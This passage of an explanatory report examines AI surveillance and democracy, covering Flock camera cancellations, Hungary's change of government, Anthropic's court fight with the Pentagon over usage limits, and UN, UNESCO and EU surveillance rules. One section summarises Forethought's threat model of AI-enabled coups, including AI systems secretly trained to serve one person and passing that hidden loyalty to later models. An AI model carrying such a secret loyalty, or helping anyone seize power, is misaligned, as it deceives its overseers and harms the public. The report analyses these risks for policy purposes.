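Other counts differ because they use different rules. Secure Justice, a campaign group in California, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026, according to TechSpot. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions but covers only one company. Cancellations rose sharply in 2026 in all the counts. In February, Michigan Public (2026) had reported at least 30 since the start of 2025.

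Many of these decisions were clearly responses to public pressure. In Tewksbury, Massachusetts, the police ended their contract because the cameras had lost the community's support. The council in El Paso, Texas, voted unanimously to shut down 150 cameras and banned officials from installing more without its approval. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras in a ballot, Crow's Nest reported. Opposition came from both left and right. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley issued statements about the cameras within hours of each other.

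Some cancellations had causes other than privacy campaigns, such as a wish to save money. Plano, Texas, turned its cameras off after the state's governor told agencies to stop funding them, and one Missouri county ended its contract after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. These are still examples of a democracy reversing course, but they don't show that officials accepted the rights argument.

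Most of Flock's customers have stayed. The company had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February, so 284 cancellations would be roughly 6 percent, even if every one of them involved Flock. Some liberals, including Austin's Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, see benefits in such systems, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Flock says its cameras helped with about a million police investigations in a year and located around 10,000 missing people. It has also responded to criticism by cutting the time it keeps records by default from 30 days to seven.

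*From Democracies to Autocracies* predicted that Flock's network would be hard to dismantle because nobody was in charge of all of it. Each town that joins makes the network more useful to the others, which gives them a reason to stay, but departures weaken that reason. In October 2026, the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would let its contract expire, partly because the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. If enough towns leave, more may follow even if their residents have not complained.

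### What a cancellation leaves behind

A city can cancel its Flock contract and still monitor cars with another company's plate readers. Denver replaced Flock with Axon, another police supplier (Breached.Company, 2026). Other cities have also switched, and privacy experts say the alternatives are no better (Diaz, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*). Englewood, a city near Denver, avoided switching by rejecting both companies' cameras at the same meeting.

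Neighbouring governments may also keep their cameras. The city of Newburgh, New York, voted to end its contract, but the neighbouring town, also called Newburgh, still has cameras.

The data can also outlast the contract. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, workers covered the cameras with bags, but the police later said the cameras were still recording licence plates. Flock's contract with Berkeley lets the company permanently keep anonymised material derived from the city's data. South Windsor, Connecticut, went further and voted to remove its cameras and delete the data on them.

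SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam's welfare system, was the only one of the six systems in the comparison that officials had definitely dismantled. It was easier to abandon because it was still at an early stage. Developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch, and a trial showed that it performed worse than the existing method. City officials could cite those results when they cancelled it. Police forces that have organised their work around cameras for years would find it much harder to stop using them.

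A single dismantled system is also very weak evidence about the effect of regime type. Four of the six systems belonged to democracies, so a system picked at random would come from a democracy two times out of three. Israel may also have stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure, but the researchers could not confirm this.

Autocracies sometimes scale back surveillance too. In December 2022, weeks after protests against its covid restrictions, the Chinese government switched off a national app that had tracked people's travel. Public anger may have influenced the decision, but no Chinese voter or elected council could have forced it, and the police kept their other ways of tracking people.

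The evidence therefore favours democracies more clearly on reversibility than on abuse. Residents of American towns got rid of working police surveillance, sometimes within weeks, against the wishes of the company that sold it. None of these studies or news reports describes people in an autocracy doing the same.

This evidence is mostly about local governments and fairly cheap equipment, though. El Paso's council could shut down the city's plate readers because the city was Flock's customer. It can't stop immigration agents from using Mobile Fortify, the federal face recognition app, in El Paso.

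## Can lock-in begin in a democracy?

American towns could get rid of their plate readers because residents were free to vote, sue and complain. A democracy would have to lose much of that freedom before its leader became impossible to remove. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader works within the political system to weaken the courts, the legislature, the press or other checks. Such a leader may not need to build a surveillance state, because earlier governments may already have bought the cameras to catch thieves.

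### From catching thieves to keeping power

The route from ordinary policing to lock-in has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|
| A democracy builds surveillance for ordinary policing | Purchase records, camera counts and police statistics |
| Checks on the government weaken | Officials defying court orders, or a leader replacing independent watchdogs with allies |
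| The leader turns the surveillance on opponents | Watchlists, search logs or testimony showing that officials picked people for their politics |
| The leader becomes harder to remove | A comparison suggesting that the opposition would have done better without the surveillance |

Democracies are clearly building AI surveillance systems. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, describes networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI cameras in cities like Chicago and New York (Tokson, 2025). It is much harder to show that surveillance has kept a leader in office, since governments also win elections because the economy is growing or the opposition is weak. The study of Chinese protests by Beraja and colleagues comes closest, but it measured unrest in an autocracy rather than who governed.

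A government can become harder to remove without achieving lock-in. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government faces an election every four years and has a 30 percent chance of losing each one. Its chance of surviving for a century is about 1 in 7,500. If surveillance and other unfair advantages cut the risk to 5 percent per election, its chance rises to 28 percent, and at 1 percent it reaches 78 percent. Even at 1 percent, it would have only an 8 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To achieve lock-in, a government would have to remove almost all the risk of defeat and keep it that low for generations.

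Leaders could use surveillance against their opponents without breaking the law. Tokson points out that a dense enough surveillance network could give American police grounds to arrest almost anyone for a minor offense such as speeding or jaywalking. After an arrest, officers may search the person, their car and, to a more limited extent, their home. If officials chose whom to arrest by their politics, each arrest could still look lawful. An investigator would have to look for a pattern across arrests, such as police enforcing the jaywalking law ten times as often against members of one party.

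Police don't currently have the staff to pursue every jaywalker. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that governments often lack the people to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour would let them use those powers selectively against opponents.

The software might also cause trouble for the leader. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that any system for predicting dissent has the same threshold problem as a police camera. Suppose a city has a million adults, 1,000 of whom are organising against the government. A sensitive setting might find 900 of them but also flag 1 percent of everyone else, which is nearly 10,000 people. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 1,000 but miss half the organisers. The article says governments lurch between the two settings, angering bystanders and then overlooking real threats, and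 gives China as an example.

This is a greater problem for a leader who still has to win elections, because the 10,000 people and their families can vote. It matters less if the leader mainly wants to frighten people, since mistaken arrests can do that too. Even by the article's account, AI may make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run.

### Why it matters how many people a leader needs

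Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them might refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000. With only ten people, it is about 90 percent.

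Real officials don't decide independently. Leaders choose loyal people, and one resignation can encourage others or frighten them into silence. A leader who needs fewer people can also be choosier. If a thousand copies of one AI system replace the officials, they may not offer a thousand separate chances of refusal, because they are likely to respond to the same order in the same way.

Tokson illustrates the safeguard with South Korea. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. The troops did not fire on the unarmed people resisting them, and within hours legislators voted to end martial law.

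Tokson argues that automated forces would not have hesitated as Yoon's soldiers did, and that machines don't become whistleblowers. That depends on how engineers design them. A police robot could be built to refuse an order to enter a parliament, and it might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But people would have to build in that refusal and stop the leader from removing it, whereas Yoon's soldiers already had consciences.

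Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power:

- **Open loyalty:** A head of state insists that military and government AI systems follow the leader's orders, even when those orders conflict with the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, trains systems to serve them while appearing to serve the public. Those systems then pass the hidden loyalty on to the next generation they help to build.
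- **Exclusive access:** A few officials or executives keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves.

In Forethought's example of backsliding, a head of state puts all leading AI development under one agency, citing national security. With sole access to the agency's systems, he wins landslides through targeted messages, watches the population and brings selective lawsuits against opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Surveillance is only one of his tools, and it works partly because he has already weakened the people who might have stopped him.

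Forethought said in April 2025 that all of this would require AI far more capable than any then available. AI systems' loyalties, open or secret, would also matter only once armies and governments relied heavily on AI. Until then, an elected leader who wants to stay in power forever still has to persuade many people to help.

If such a leader succeeded, the consequences would depend as much on the country as on the method. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. It says that country is the United States, and could later be China. A coup in a poor autocracy could be terrible for its people without reaching nearly as far. This helps explain why Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI as a greater danger than most autocracies.

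Most of the proposed safeguards have to be in place before the crisis. Tokson wants American courts to assume, when they review AI camera networks, that police will use them everywhere and aggressively. Judges might let officers search footage after a reported crime, but only for places or people obviously connected with it. He also proposes civilian boards that could approve or reject police systems. Neither safeguard would do much good if a leader had already taken over the courts and the boards.

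Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies and that no one person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI developers train their systems to obey the law and use contracts to limit what governments may do with those systems. Forethought notes that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, but in 2026 the American government tried to make a supplier change its terms.

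### Hungary votes its government out

Hungary is a test case for democratic backsliding with much less advanced technology. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010 and won the next three elections. For years, V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it held elections but did not meet democratic standards.

In 2021, Orbán's government passed what it called a child-protection law. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that the law severely restricted minors' access to books, films and exhibitions about people who were not heterosexual. Bookshops had to seal books with gay themes in plastic. The government later restricted adults too, using the law to ban Pride marches (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungary's New Government to Repeal the Gay-Propaganda Law*). Rights campaigners fear that cameras police buy to find violent criminals will similarly be put to wider use.

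In April 2026, the European Court of Justice ruled that the child-protection law violated EU law. That month, Péter Magyar's conservative Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in parliament, and he took office in May. In June, tens of thousands of people joined a Budapest Pride march that the new government allowed without restrictions (Lavers, 2026, *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march*).

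Parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove the anti-gay provisions from the law. Bayer reports that human-rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw important gaps. Orbán's government had already barred legal recognition of transgender people's gender identity in 2020, before the 2021 law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026).

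Orbán's defeat shows that his rule was not locked in, because voters could still change Hungary's government. Whatever surveillance powers he had did not keep him in office. A country can also recover after V-Dem stops classifying it as a democracy, which is a good reason not to treat every backsliding government as permanent.

Orbán's defeat doesn't show how close Hungary came to lock-in, or that another leader with better technology would lose. He still depended on police officers, election officials and civil servants, so we don't know what would have happened if AI could have replaced them. Hungary also belonged to the EU, whose highest court could rule against its government, while the United States has no comparable outside court.

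The size of Tisza's victory also mattered, because a two-thirds majority lets Magyar change even the constitution. A party with a bare majority could have taken office but been unable to repeal rules its predecessor had entrenched in it. The same two-thirds majority leaves the opposition with little power to restrain Magyar, so Hungary still needs to rebuild its checks on government.

An Orbán victory would not have proved lock-in either, because popular governments also win elections, and sixteen or twenty years in power is far short of centuries. It would be better evidence if, over many elections, most voters wanted a change and could not get one because the government could identify and stop anyone who tried to organise it.

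### How far have American checks weakened?

V-Dem's 2025 report, which *From Democracies to Autocracies* used to compare six systems, classed the United States as a liberal democracy. By V-Dem's definitions, an electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive. A fall from liberal to electoral democracy would therefore suggest that these restraints had weakened. But the 2025 report covered only events through 2024, before Donald Trump began his second term, so its rating does not reflect his conduct in that term.

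V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgements, such as whether a government respects court rulings. Critics argue that experts may mark a country down because they dislike its leader or because people around them are talking about democratic decline. These critics prefer facts that anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections. Those facts are harder to dispute but slower to show a decline, since a president could undermine the courts for four years before voters could respond.

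Individual disputes can show more directly whether a check on government power still works. One of the most revealing is over a private company's refusal to let the government use its AI for surveillance, a check that no constitution mentions.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

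In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and was not reliable enough to fight without human control.

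On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth threatened otherwise to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. So the government was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

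The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Emil Michael, one of his senior officials, told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

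### Should a supplier limit lawful uses?

The Pentagon had a serious argument based on democracy. Americans elect the president and Congress, and courts decide what the law allows. If a company forbids something lawful, an unelected business executive has overruled those institutions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. At the February meeting, he called its concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them.

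The Pentagon also feared that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. In January, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling. Michael added that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, a commander could reasonably worry about whether anyone would answer the call.

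Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, change a model already in use or switch it off. Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. These are good answers to the fear of a sudden shutdown, but they don't settle who should decide about future models, which Anthropic trains.

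Forethought's work supports both sides of the debate over contract limits. Such limits could stop a president from using AI against the public, but Forethought also lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to seize power. A government is right not to want its army to depend on one company's hidden choices. It could reduce that danger by inspecting the models and using several suppliers, without requiring each supplier to allow every use the law does not yet forbid.

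### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued over both designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them, together with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. The laws differed, but so did the judges' view of why the government had acted:

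| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A law on buying national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
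| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She thought officials had shown no real fear of sabotage, partly because they kept negotiating with the company and later discussed using its newer model, Mythos. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling limits how the government may punish a company that refuses its terms, but does not require the government to accept the company's terms.

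Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that government lawyers had told Lin at a July hearing that AI models were too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check like ordinary hardware. That is partly true, but it applies to every company's models. According to Lin, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, which left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

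Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the D.C. Circuit's majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not use the old version forever. Katsas also raised the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

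In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She thought it required deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's warning matters most for democratic backsliding. If a government can label any company that refuses a lawful use a security threat, each remaining supplier has a strong reason to agree to such uses in advance. The majority would answer that Congress gave the defense secretary this power, and that judges are poorly suited to running military purchasing. Congress could still narrow the law, so the ruling has not removed every check.

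On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one. When Lin ruled, the government was expected to appeal against her decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

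### A limit that covered Americans

The lawsuits concern the government's treatment of Anthropic. They don't show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans, and neither court had to decide whether such surveillance would be legal. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that an American leader is using AI against opponents, but better evidence that a government will put heavy pressure on a company that tries to rule out that use in advance.

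Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War also shows that a developer can fear autocracies without trusting its own government. Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the dangers he described, and he supplied the American military partly to contain autocracies, but he still refused a demand from that military at great commercial risk. Two rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported Anthropic's request for emergency relief in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation joined another brief for Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

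But one company's refusal is a safeguard that a government can easily get around. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic being punished. The deal's terms reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Forethought wants to make it harder for any one company to control the army. Buying AI from several companies does this, but it also lets a government replace a company that refuses. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever model it used.

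Anthropic's limit also protected only Americans. The same terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, so they gave little protection to the woman in Leeds whose messages interested an American agency. Concern about lock-in gives a reason to draw the line there, because a president who wanted to stay in office forever would need to watch American voters, judges and journalists much more than people abroad.

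Anthropic objected partly because surveillance might entrench a president. Reuters reported that the company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. People outside the United States, for example in Leeds, have those rights too.

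## What have states already agreed about surveillance?

In 2013, governments at the United Nations argued about whether American intelligence agencies had any duty to respect foreigners' privacy. That June, journalists had begun publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency and its British partner were collecting phone and internet data from people around the world. Brazil's president and Germany's chancellor were among the reported targets, and their governments wrote a resolution on privacy for the UN General Assembly.

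Since then, states have accepted several more texts that deal with surveillance, including non-binding UN resolutions and a European Union law with fines that can exceed €35 million.

### A resolution aimed at Washington

Brazil and Germany circulated their draft on 1 November 2013. It named no country, but NDTV (2013) reported that UN diplomats said it was clearly aimed at the United States. The draft expressed concern about "human rights violations and abuses" resulting from the surveillance of communications, including those of people abroad. It singled out "massive surveillance", according to EFF, the American digital rights group.

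The US government backed the resolution in public while trying to change it in private. Just Security's *The New US "Red Line"* describes a leaked memo listing American "redlines" for the negotiations. American diplomats wanted to remove anything suggesting that their country had to respect the privacy of foreigners overseas. The German Federal Foreign Office (2013) recalled that some other states had at first accepted a duty to protect privacy only on their own territory.

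Their argument depended on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Each member promises to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States interprets this to mean that a person must meet both conditions, so the woman in Leeds would have no claim against it. The UN committee that monitors the treaty thinks a state also owes these rights to people abroad who are within its power, though it is debatable whether reading someone's email counts as having power over them.

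The negotiators' main compromise was to stop describing mass surveillance as a possible human-rights violation, according to *UN advances Internet privacy resolution* (2013). In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), states instead expressed concern about the "negative impact" surveillance might have on human rights, especially on a mass scale. The difference matters because a state has to stop a violation but may be able to justify a negative impact. For example, police who search a murderer's flat with a proper warrant affect his privacy without violating his rights.

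Human Rights Watch's *UN: Reject Mass Surveillance* (2013) nevertheless described the draft as "relatively undamaged" by the efforts of the United States and its allies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The final text still mentioned surveillance abroad, which the American memo had treated as the most sensitive subject. The United States found the text acceptable, and the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 18 December, according to its record of the decision.

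The General Assembly called on states to end privacy violations, to have independent bodies oversee their surveillance, and to review their practices, "including mass surveillance". It did not define mass surveillance or ask anyone to stop it. It declared that "unlawful or arbitrary" surveillance violates the right to privacy, but the treaty already forbade such surveillance, and governments consider their own programmes lawful.

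General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so their force comes mostly from the treaties they are based on. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but interprets it narrowly. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. When a resolution restates existing obligations, China therefore has fewer to meet than most democracies do.

### The same request, eleven years later

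The UN General Assembly passed another privacy resolution in 2014 and has passed one every two years since. Russia was among the sponsors of the 2014 draft. Five years later, its police tracked down Nikolay Glukhin for a peaceful protest. Sponsoring the draft gave Russia a chance to embarrass the United States without requiring it to change anything at home.

In the 2014 debate, while Islamic State controlled parts of Iraq and Syria, Britain and Australia argued that governments also had to protect their citizens from threats. The first draft that year referred to a UN human-rights report that argued surveillance had to be proportionate, legitimate and necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that the Five Eyes probably found the final text much easier to accept.

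Two of those principles, necessity and proportionality, are in the latest version, the UN General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024). It is four times as long as the first and includes several paragraphs on AI. The verbs show how much states were willing to promise:

| Subject | What the General Assembly did in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Any interference with privacy | *Recalled* that states should keep it legal, necessary and proportionate |
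| Face recognition and other remote biometric surveillance | *Stressed* that it raises serious concerns about proportionality if it lacks proper safeguards |
| Mass surveillance | *Called upon* states to review their laws and practices regularly |
| AI that cannot comply with human-rights law, or that puts rights at undue risk | *Encouraged* states to stop using it until they have adequate safeguards |

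The sentence on face recognition helps campaigners because states accepted in it that the technology's "broad impact on large numbers of people" is one reason to doubt that it is proportionate. The judges in Edward Bridges's case thought the number of people scanned in Cardiff made little difference, because the effect on each was negligible. A British court doesn't have to follow the General Assembly, but a lawyer could now cite a text adopted at the UN to argue that the number matters.

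The sentence on stopping harmful AI is the closest the resolution comes to a ban. But each government decides for itself whether its system complies with human-rights law, and no UN inspector checks. To argue that they comply, London's police could point to their published policy on watchlists, and Hong Kong's to the inspector who approves each search. States still only have to review their mass surveillance, as in 2013.

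Germany's delegate said the new language on AI showed a "collective commitment to addressing emerging privacy risks" (German Mission to the UN, *Statement by Germany on the United Nations General Assembly Third Committee Resolution*, 2024). This is evidence that governments agree on what the risks are.

In November 2026, UN member states voted 167 to 4, with 8 abstentions, for a related resolution on protecting human-rights defenders from new technology, according to *UNGA81* (2026) by ISHR, a group that supports such defenders. The resolution, led by Norway, deals with spyware, biometric surveillance and AI, and condemns governments that silence or harm activists in other countries. It should therefore be of some use to a Chinese exile in London whom Beijing has identified from pictures of a protest. But the organisations that campaigned for it acknowledged, in ISHR's *Civil society call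 for support for the resolution on human rights defenders* (2026), that it would create no new standards or obligations.

### UNESCO rejects mass surveillance

The plainest rejection of mass surveillance that China has accepted is UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted it on 23 November 2021. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes the key sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly.

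China was one of the 193 member states that adopted the recommendation, including its sentence against mass surveillance. The United States took no part in the adoption because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023.

That tells us very little about China's intentions. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" during the negotiations but named no government. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for the agency, said such uses of AI were invasive and infringed on human rights, but she didn't name a government either. China had published its own AI ethics guidelines more than a month earlier, so it may have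 wanted to be seen as taking the subject seriously.

The Chinese government also gave up very little by agreeing. In the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), UNESCO's General Conference asks members to apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Under UNESCO's constitution, members must put a recommendation before their national authorities and report on what they have done about it, but a government can do both without removing any cameras.

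A government that wanted to comply would still have to work out what mass surveillance was, and different definitions give very different answers:

| If mass surveillance means... | London's face recognition vans | Flock's plate readers | Xinjiang's police platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning people whom nobody suspects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping records of people whom nobody suspects | No, if police delete the data at once | Yes | Yes |
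| Watching a population without legal authority | No, according to the High Court | It depends on the state | No, according to the Chinese government |

The first definition would require Britain to withdraw its vans, and the third would let China keep its platform. A British minister and a Chinese official could both endorse UNESCO's sentence, because each could take it to apply only to the other country's cameras.

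The sentence's position in the text adds to the uncertainty. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the ban comes under the principle of "necessity and proportionality". This could mean that mass surveillance is always disproportionate, as many rights campaigners believe. But a government could argue that the ban does not cover surveillance it has shown to be proportionate. The recommendation leaves room for that argument elsewhere by allowing limits on human rights if they are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

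The recommendation still makes it harder for a Chinese diplomat to call opposition to mass surveillance a purely Western idea, because Beijing accepted the wording. Campaigners in a democracy can also quote that wording to their own ministers. This works best where newspapers can print a comparison of the wording with the government's conduct and ministers have to worry about the next election.

### A treaty that leaves out national security

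The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation whose court decided Glukhin's case, has written a treaty on AI. Its 46 member states negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China took no part, and Russia had lost its membership in 2022 after invading Ukraine. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. Signatories are bound only if they ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

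The convention requires its members to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Members must also assess the risks of each system and give people a way to complain. The convention applies fully to public authorities, including the police, but each state has some choice about how it deals with private companies.

In the preamble, the parties oppose using AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". The binding articles do not ban any particular use of AI, but they require each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. A country that considered live face recognition acceptable could carry out the assessment and keep using the technology.

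Under Article 3, a state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its "national security interests", and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. The parties state their understanding that security agencies will still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions, but this only reminds states of duties they have under other treaties. Because of the exemption, the convention's new procedures for complaints and risk assessment need not apply to an intelligence agency.

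The exemption matters to both agendas. A rights campaigner would want somebody outside the agency to check its watchlist. Someone worried about lock-in would notice that a leader who wanted to monitor the opposition would probably call them a threat to national security. In Forethought's imagined coup, the head of state cites national security to justify taking control of AI development. The convention's reference to democratic institutions is supposed to rule out such uses of the exemption, but the government invoking it would also be the first to interpret it.

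### What the EU actually bans

The EU's AI Act goes much further. It became law in 2024, and its bans took effect on 2 February 2025. It binds all 27 member states, along with foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so a police force may face a smaller fine or none.

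Three of the bans concern surveillance directly. The simplest makes it illegal to build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV, as Clearview AI does. Police have no exception, even in murder investigations. But the ban covers the AI systems that do the scraping, so it is less clear how it applies to an officer who searches a database that somebody else has already built.

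The ban on live face recognition has many more conditions. Police may not use "real-time" biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

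The country must first pass a law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each operation. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of these police rules.

If Britain were still in the EU, London's system would not meet this standard, because a senior police officer approves each operation. The Metropolitan Police also could not have scanned the Notting Hill Carnival for registered sex offenders in general, only for particular people who fitted one of the exceptions. The Act would not satisfy campaigners who want a total ban, because a camera used to find one murderer still scans everyone in view.

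The word "real-time" also leaves a gap. The ban covers identification without significant delay, including short delays that police might introduce to get around it. If officers film a demonstration on Saturday and search for faces the following week, they are using retrospective face recognition, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not ban. They generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority to search for a known suspect, but not when they first try to identify someone if they have objective evidence linking that person to a crime.

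This gap mattered in Hungary within weeks of the bans taking effect. In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's party changed the law to let police use face recognition to identify and fine people who attended prohibited events, including Budapest Pride. Attending a banned march is not on the list of 16 serious crimes, so live identification for that purpose would have broken EU law. Campaigners and lawyers disputed whether the Act covered a search of the footage some days later. Tens of thousands of people marched that June anyway. The EU could not switch off the cameras in Budapest beforehand and would have had to act through regulators and courts.

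### Exceptions for spies and borders

The AI Act does not apply to systems that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU members insist on this exemption because their treaties leave national security to each country. The exemption is limited to exclusive use, so if an intelligence service lent its face recognition system to detectives investigating burglaries, that use would come under the Act. But an intelligence service that scanned faces in a square for its own national security work would not need to fit any of the three exceptions or obtain the independent approval the Act requires.

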